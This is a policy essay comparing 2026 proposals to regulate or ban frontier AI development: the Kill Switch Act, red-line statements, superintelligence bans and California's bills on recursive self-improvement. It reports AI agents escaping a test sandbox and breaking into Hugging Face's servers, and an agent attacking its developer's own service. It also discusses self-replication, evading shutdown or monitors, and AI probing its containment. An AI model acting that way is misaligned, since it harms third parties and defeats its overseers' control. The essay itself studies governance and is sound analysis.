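Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the federal government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

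The 30 days count back from a release date, so a model with no release date never enters the process. Even if the company releases a model, much of its development may be over by the time the 30 days begin. METR found early this year that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used a more forceful power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

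This shows that the government can take a model off the market very quickly. However, Anthropic kept the weights, and withdrawing a product does not stop its developer from training a successor. Export controls could in principle do more, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals and barring their access might disrupt a company's internal work. But a nationality rule is a poor substitute for a safety rule, because it would still let American staff run the same model in the same faulty sandbox.

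### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down an AI system. The bill has not become law, but Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

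The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order any proportionate action. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and could go to court, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying could cost the company $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records.

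The bill's definitions leave unclear whether it covers unreleased models. The bill covers a company that operates an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, offers "such technology" to others, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. On a broad reading, OpenAI qualifies because of the models it sells, and its duties then extend to every sufficiently large system it has, including prototypes. A narrower reading limits those duties to the systems it sells. Neither reading covers a company that sells nothing. The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and could clarify whether unreleased models are covered.

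The company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. This definition is much broader than the state definitions, since a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

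But the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* both note this exclusion, and Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical attack apparently would not trigger the emergency power.

One could argue, however, that the test ended when the agents escaped the sandbox and that everything afterwards was a real attack. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as testing in a "controlled environment", and nobody was controlling the agents' environment once they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

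That works for red-teaming but less well for "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. OpenAI's agents were still attempting a structured test while they attacked Hugging Face. The bill also repeats the exclusion in its definition of loss of control. The attack probably would not have been reportable, although a regulator could reasonably disagree.

The exclusion would produce strange results. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent attacked the company's own package service during ordinary training, and failed. Training may not count as testing, so this attack might have been reportable even though the successful attack on another company was not. OpenAI could reply that the agent was pursuing its assigned goal by a forbidden method, a case the definition of loss of control does not clearly address.

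The exclusion matters even more for the shutdown power, because the Secretary can issue an order only after a covered incident. If an escape during a test does not count, the government can neither demand a report nor stop the agents. Legislators may not have had this case in mind. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Legislators could fix the problem by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside its test environment. Developers could still provoke bad behaviour in a sandbox without filing a report each time.

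### One hacking model under each regime

Suppose an American company earns $2 billion a year from its public AI models. It trains a new general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, using $300 million of computing. The model can find zero-days without help, and the company never plans to release it. Staff in California, New York, Chicago and Paris use it for research. During a hacking test, the model escapes and breaks into another firm's computers, and that firm spends $5 million on repairs. Nobody is hurt, and the model does not deceive its developer.

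| Regime | Status, December 2026 | Duties during training | Duties during internal use | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Probably none | Risk assessment, if use in Paris counts | Perhaps a report, if the Act covers the model |
| California | In force | Follow a published framework; secure the weights | Regular risk summaries | No report |
| New York | From January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Regular risk summaries | No report |
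| Illinois | From January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Disclosure statement; later a framework | Regular risk summaries; later annual audits | No report |
| Federal early access | Voluntary | None | None | None |
| Export controls | Used in June | None specific to safety | Commerce might restrict foreign nationals | No report |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Ability to shut the model down, on the broad reading | The same | Probably no report or shutdown order |

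If the model had instead broken into the other firm while helping an engineer with ordinary work, the testing exclusion in the Kill Switch Act would not apply. On the broad reading, the company would probably have to report a loss of control within 15 days, and the Secretary could order a shutdown. The state laws would still not require a report, though they might if the model had also hidden its actions from the company's monitors.

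If the damage exceeded $1 billion, all three state laws, once in force, would require a report, even if the attack began in a test. The company would have 15 days to file it in California and 72 hours in New York, and the news would probably be public by then.

The company would not have needed official approval to train the model under any of these versions. Some bills before Congress would go further and forbid certain kinds of development.

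## Proposals to ban or limit the development of such systems

A ban on a dangerous kind of AI can forbid building it, releasing it, or letting it do certain things. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so a ban on release would not have affected it. American law already forbids breaking into other people's computers, but that did not stop the agents. Only a rule about building or testing the prototype could have applied in time. Many current proposals mix these kinds of ban, sometimes in a single sentence.

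### The red-line statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, agreed in Beijing in March 2024, opposes any AI system "able to copy or improve itself" unless a human explicitly approves and assists. The same red line covers an AI system creating new systems at least as capable as itself. Another covers systems able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own.

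The words "able to" make these limits on capability, so a developer would cross the line by building a system with the relevant skill, even if nobody used that skill. The scientists' red line on power-seeking is worded to cover only what a system does.

Nine months later, the Fudan group reported that two open models could launch working copies of themselves. A person had told the models to do this, which counts as approval, but a model that can copy itself when told to can presumably also do so without being told. On a literal reading, a system that crosses this line can now run on a personal computer, and no disaster has followed. The scientists probably meant an AI that nobody could remove, which is much harder to build than one that can copy itself.

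The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, signed as an organisation.

The organisers ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but they do not endorse any particular one and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Their example for self-replication would prohibit the "development and deployment" of systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation. Their example for hacking would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI's July tests would not have broken that rule, because the company released nothing.

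The call was easier to sign because it left the lines undefined, but this postponed the hardest part, which was agreeing on them. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments had no binding agreement on hacking, self-replication or self-improvement.

### Calls for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, staff of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as Meta's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, and Pachocki.

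In September, several heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They wanted an international institution to govern AI, according to *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel's (2026) reply for the Future of Life Institute. Brakel welcomed the proposal but thought it too slow. He wanted countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. Four days earlier, AI Safety Connect had published a civil society statement on the same subject.

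### Bills to forbid development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the broadest American bill on 23 September. According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which they define in two ways:

- a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so;
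- a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

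Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill closer to that narrower idea. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary that Khanna gave CNBC before introducing the bill. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or logging would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system.

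A bill in the United Kingdom also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

### California's December bills

On 7 December, the first day of their new session, California legislators introduced several bills on the development stage of AI. State Senator Jerry McNerney wants to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). His proposal appears to be SB 11, which Mowshowitz (2026) calls an outright moratorium in *RTFB*.

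Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, California's existing AI safety law. It would lower the law's compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it, and state-assigned evaluators would work inside large companies. The state could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

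SB 27, a bill from State Senator Josh Becker, would limit the pace of research without forbidding any particular system. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes its two main limits, which would start on 1 April 2027. The first caps the share of its computing that a very large developer may use for frontier research. The second is a waiting period after each change to a model's weights, during which the company may train, test and sell the model but may not use it to automate frontier research. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Violations could cost $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but would not carry prison sentences.

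| Proposal | Status | Limits on building | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Scientists' statement, 2024 | No systems able to copy or improve themselves without human approval, or to carry out damaging cyberattacks | No actions that unduly increase a system's power |
| Global Call | Campaign since 2025 | Only as examples | Only as examples, including uncontrolled release of hacking agents |
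| Sanders and Casar | Bill in Congress | Superintelligence banned; advanced AI paused | Same ban on deployment |
| Khanna | Planned in September | Self-improving models banned until an agency approves | Licences for training and deployment |
| California SB 11 | Bill | Temporary pause on self-improving AI | |
| California AB 1 | Bill | State may suspend training | Assessment before internal use and release |
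| California SB 27 | Bill | No system banned | Limits on research computing and on using new models for research |

The California session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November for allegedly losing control of its models, sponsors both AB 1 and SB 27. Congress might override both bills. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on model development for three years, although nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

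The case for a ban depends on whether a law can define what it forbids, whether anyone can detect violations, whether rivals will comply, and whether the safety gained outweighs the benefits lost.

### Defining the forbidden system

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban. The objection has some force, because "superintelligence" normally means something far beyond human ability, but a system only has to match people across a broad range of tasks to meet the bill's first definition. Sanders and Casar could reply that a law that applied only once a machine had surpassed everyone would come too late. That justifies a low threshold, but the bill then needs a test companies can use to determine whether a system meets it, especially when a mistake could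 mean prison.

Three cases show how much the wording matters.

If a company trains a coding model that learns to hack without the company intending it, the company has built a system forbidden under the Beijing statement, although nobody could have been sure of this before training. In practice, the ban would require the company to stop once tests revealed the skill, which gives it a reason not to test. Supporters could require regular tests by outsiders, and could fairly argue that anyone training a strong coding model today should expect it to hack. But if hacking skill comes with programming skill, a ban on models that can hack comes close to a ban on good coding models. The critics have the stronger argument here, and rules on containment and access would be easier to justify.

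A security firm might use an AI to break into clients' networks, with their permission, and report the flaws. Sanders and Casar want the agency they propose to remove the capability for "unauthorized" attacks, but authorization depends on the firm's contract with the client, and the same weights could be used to attack anyone. A ban on building such systems would take the tool away from defenders. Legislators could exempt approved firms, as they do with explosives, but that would turn the ban into a licensing system.

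A laboratory could have a human approve every change its AI proposes without reading it. This would meet the requirement for "explicit human authorization" in the Global Call's example. The Beijing statement also requires human "assistance", and clicking a button hardly qualifies, although this is arguable. Khanna's bill might not apply either, if a human's click means that the model is not changing its controls by itself.

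A law could require meaningful approval, and inspectors could test for it by planting, for example, ten flawed changes in the review queue. A reviewer who catches only half of such flaws would miss all ten about one time in 1,000, so a laboratory that approves all ten is almost certainly not reading them. SB 27 does not need such a test because its limits on computing and waiting time apply whether or not anyone approved the changes.

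It seems possible to define recursive self-improvement well enough for a law if the definition refers to things an inspector can count. However, a legal definition cannot change the fact that nearly all strong coding models are able to hack.

### Detecting violations

Large training runs are hard to hide because they require large purchases of chips and electricity. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days.

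A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 2,900 chips for the same period. Renting them costs roughly $17 million to $28 million at the prices Palisade quotes. A company that owns hundreds of thousands of chips could do such a run in a small part of one data centre, and an outsider could not detect it by looking at the building. Self-replication is even harder to detect, because models small enough for a personal computer can already do it in laboratory conditions.

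Recursive self-improvement can happen entirely on a company's existing chips, so enforcing limits on it would require inspections inside the company. Brakel notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site inspectors in September, and Khanna's bill would put independent auditors in every frontier laboratory. Inspectors could check a random sample of a company's computing jobs instead of all of them. If 1% of the jobs broke the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one violation about 95% of the time. Inspectors would also have to recognise the violation, which is harder if the company has disguised it, for example by labelling forbidden research as customer service.

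Supporters can also argue that large companies struggle to keep secrets. In November, more than two dozen sources talked to reporters about the internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they had no legal duty to do so. Whistleblower protections, which AB 1 would strengthen, could therefore be one of the cheapest forms of verification, although they would work less well in countries where speaking out is dangerous.

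Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification. In principle, chips could keep tamper-resistant records of their computations, which an inspector could compare with what the company declared. This would let rival countries check each other without handing over their models. But Brakel describes hardware verification as something that could enable a future agreement, so a ban that took effect next year would have to rely mainly on people to check compliance.

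### Rivals that keep going

Anthropic argued in June that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories to agree on when it starts, when it ends and who oversees it. According to the statement, quoted by Dawn, a company that paused alone would change "who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that is missing. When the Global Call appeared in 2025, Semafor wrote that the United States and China were unlikely to pause to enact red lines.

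A national law solves part of this problem because it binds all the companies in one country. A country whose companies are six months ahead could pause for three months and still be ahead, as long as its rivals did not speed up. Rivals that learn by copying the leader's models would slow down. However, three months is very little time to do safety research or write a treaty.

Sanders and Casar, and separately Khanna, want the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls against countries that refuse. The Global Call's organisers cite the chemical weapons treaty, under which inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. They also cite the 1997 ban on landmines, which many countries adopted although the largest military powers stayed out. This precedent is less helpful because landmines harm people where they are buried,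 so a country gains a good deal by clearing its own territory. An AI agent can attack a company on another continent, so a treaty without the countries that build the strongest models would protect its members very little.

The best argument that rivals might comply is that a government gains nothing from a system it cannot control. Chinese scientists helped to write the Beijing statement, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at their 2026 summit. But governments have a much stronger shared interest in preventing loss of control than in limiting hacking, because many of them want hacking tools for themselves. An agreement on self-improvement therefore looks more achievable than one on hacking.

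### The benefits a ban would give up

A ban would delay any benefits the banned systems might bring, such as medicines and fixes for insecure software. Developers also argue that they need more powerful AI to make later AI safe. Fortune (2026) attributes this view to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that Pachocki repeated it in September. He also called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky.

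This argument is serious because Claude agents have already done well in one safety experiment. But it supports using a model for safety research, which companies can do without letting the model design its successor. SB 27 makes this distinction by exempting safety and security work from the waiting period. A company might then describe ordinary research as safety research, and inspectors would sometimes struggle to tell the two apart, because understanding a model better often makes it more useful too.

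Whether a pause is worth its cost depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a one-year pause costs 1% of the world's annual output and a catastrophe would cost 20 years of output. The pause is then worth it if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.01 ÷ 20, or one in 2,000, which people who take the danger seriously will consider a very small reduction.

Critics can accept the size of the catastrophe and still argue that a ban would not reduce the risk, or would increase it by handing the lead to somebody less careful. If they are right, the ban is not worthwhile however large the potential damage, so the fourth claim depends heavily on the third. A ban that most leading developers obeyed would probably be worth a year's delay for recursive self-improvement, where a mistake could be permanent. The case for banning hacking models is much weaker, because defenders would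 lose a tool they already rely on.

### Licences, limits and proof

Legislators who accept only part of this reasoning have several alternatives to a ban, and each needs a different kind of verification.

A **licence for each training run** would let an agency refuse the most dangerous projects and allow the rest. Khanna's agency would license both training and deployment. To find unlicensed runs, it could require chip makers and data centres to report large customers, and auditors inside each company could check that a run matched its application. The Beijing scientists proposed a milder version, in which developers would register large runs. A government would then know which runs exist, but an official would still have to decide what to do about them.

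Mowshowitz rejects the common objection that such rules protect big companies from competition. He argues that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier laboratories, so they would burden OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not their smaller rivals.

A **limit on computing power** is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without understanding the model. But it becomes less effective as training methods improve. If training became 2.5 times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁵ operations two years from now would achieve what takes about 6 × 10²⁵ today. Regulators would then have to either keep lowering the limit, which would affect more and more companies, or allow steadily stronger models.

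**Proof of safety before training** would put the burden on the developer. The Beijing scientists would accept rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Before training, though, a developer could offer only forecasts and results from smaller models, and independent reviewers could check the reasoning but not the model itself. Proof about the model's sandbox would be a more realistic requirement. A developer might prove that the sandbox software has no memory errors, or show an inspector that no cable connects the sandbox to the internet. Such evidence would not show what the model would try to do, but it would have been enough to protect Hugging Face.

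**Caps on automated research** are the newest idea and the most specific to recursive self-improvement. A percentage cap delays research without stopping its growth. If a company's research share falls from *s*₀ to *s*₁, and its total computing doubles every *T* months, its research computing regains its old level after

T × log₂(s₀ ÷ s₁)

months. With a doubling time of eight months, a drop from 80% to 40% costs eight months, and a drop from 80% to 60% costs a little over three. The company could shorten the delay by buying chips faster. One OpenAI employee, known online as roon, supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about caps of this kind, according to Mowshowitz.

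The waiting period addresses the feedback loop more directly. If a model has to be 90 days old before it can help design its successor, a company can complete only about four generations a year, however capable the models become. A developer could file a dated digital fingerprint of each model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. An inspector could then check whether the model doing research was old enough. Improvements made outside the weights would not restart the waiting period. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved by rewriting the program around a model whose weights never changed.

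Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, which gives their criticisms more weight. Their main worry is that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. A new model just below that threshold may already be better than the older, larger models that companies could use after a wait of several months, so companies could do their research with small models. Companies might also let start-ups do the research and then buy the results. Independent checks of the companies' computing reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Even so, Lifland and colleagues think that, on an optimistic view, the bill could provide about a year of extra time. That seems possible only if legislators close the exemption and bring the checks forward.

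### Precedents from biology

Biologists have limited their own research several times before anyone was hurt. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California, where the Future of Life Institute later held its AI conference. They replaced the pause with containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier, and still barred a few experiments. One safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

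Asilomar is a good precedent for matching containment to danger and for lifting restrictions when evidence improves, but a weaker one for compliance. Most of the scientists depended on public grants, which the government could withhold, while AI developers have private investors and enormous sums at stake. Unlike bacteria, an AI system might also learn about its containment and look for a way around it. The equivalent of the weakened bacterium would be a model that cannot function outside the developer's computers, and nobody knows how to build a useful one.

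Gain-of-function research makes a germ more infectious or more harmful, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. It resembles AI capability testing, where studying a danger can also create it. In January 2012, after two teams made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which lasted about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, then resumed in December 2017 under a new review process.

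These pauses show how hard it is to define which research to restrict. They stopped some work that was useful for public health, so officials let some of the affected projects restart early. A funding pause also did not bind private laboratories or other countries. The same weakness would be far more serious for AI, because private companies do most of the relevant work.

The closest precedent for a ban on building something is the call not to create mirror life. The molecules of living things have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove. Mirror bacteria would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness, and might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making mirror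 cells. They thought the technology was at least a decade away, and they did not object to using mirror molecules in medicines.

A red line works for mirror bacteria because they are easy to define, do not exist yet, would be of little use to anyone and could not be made by accident. None of the three kinds of AI system meets all these conditions. Models that can hack already exist and are valuable, and they gain the ability from ordinary training in programming. Small models can already copy themselves. Fully automated self-improvement comes closest, because it does not exist yet and a company would have to arrange it deliberately. But companies are approaching it through a series of useful steps and, unlike with mirror bacteria, the reward for getting there first could be immense.
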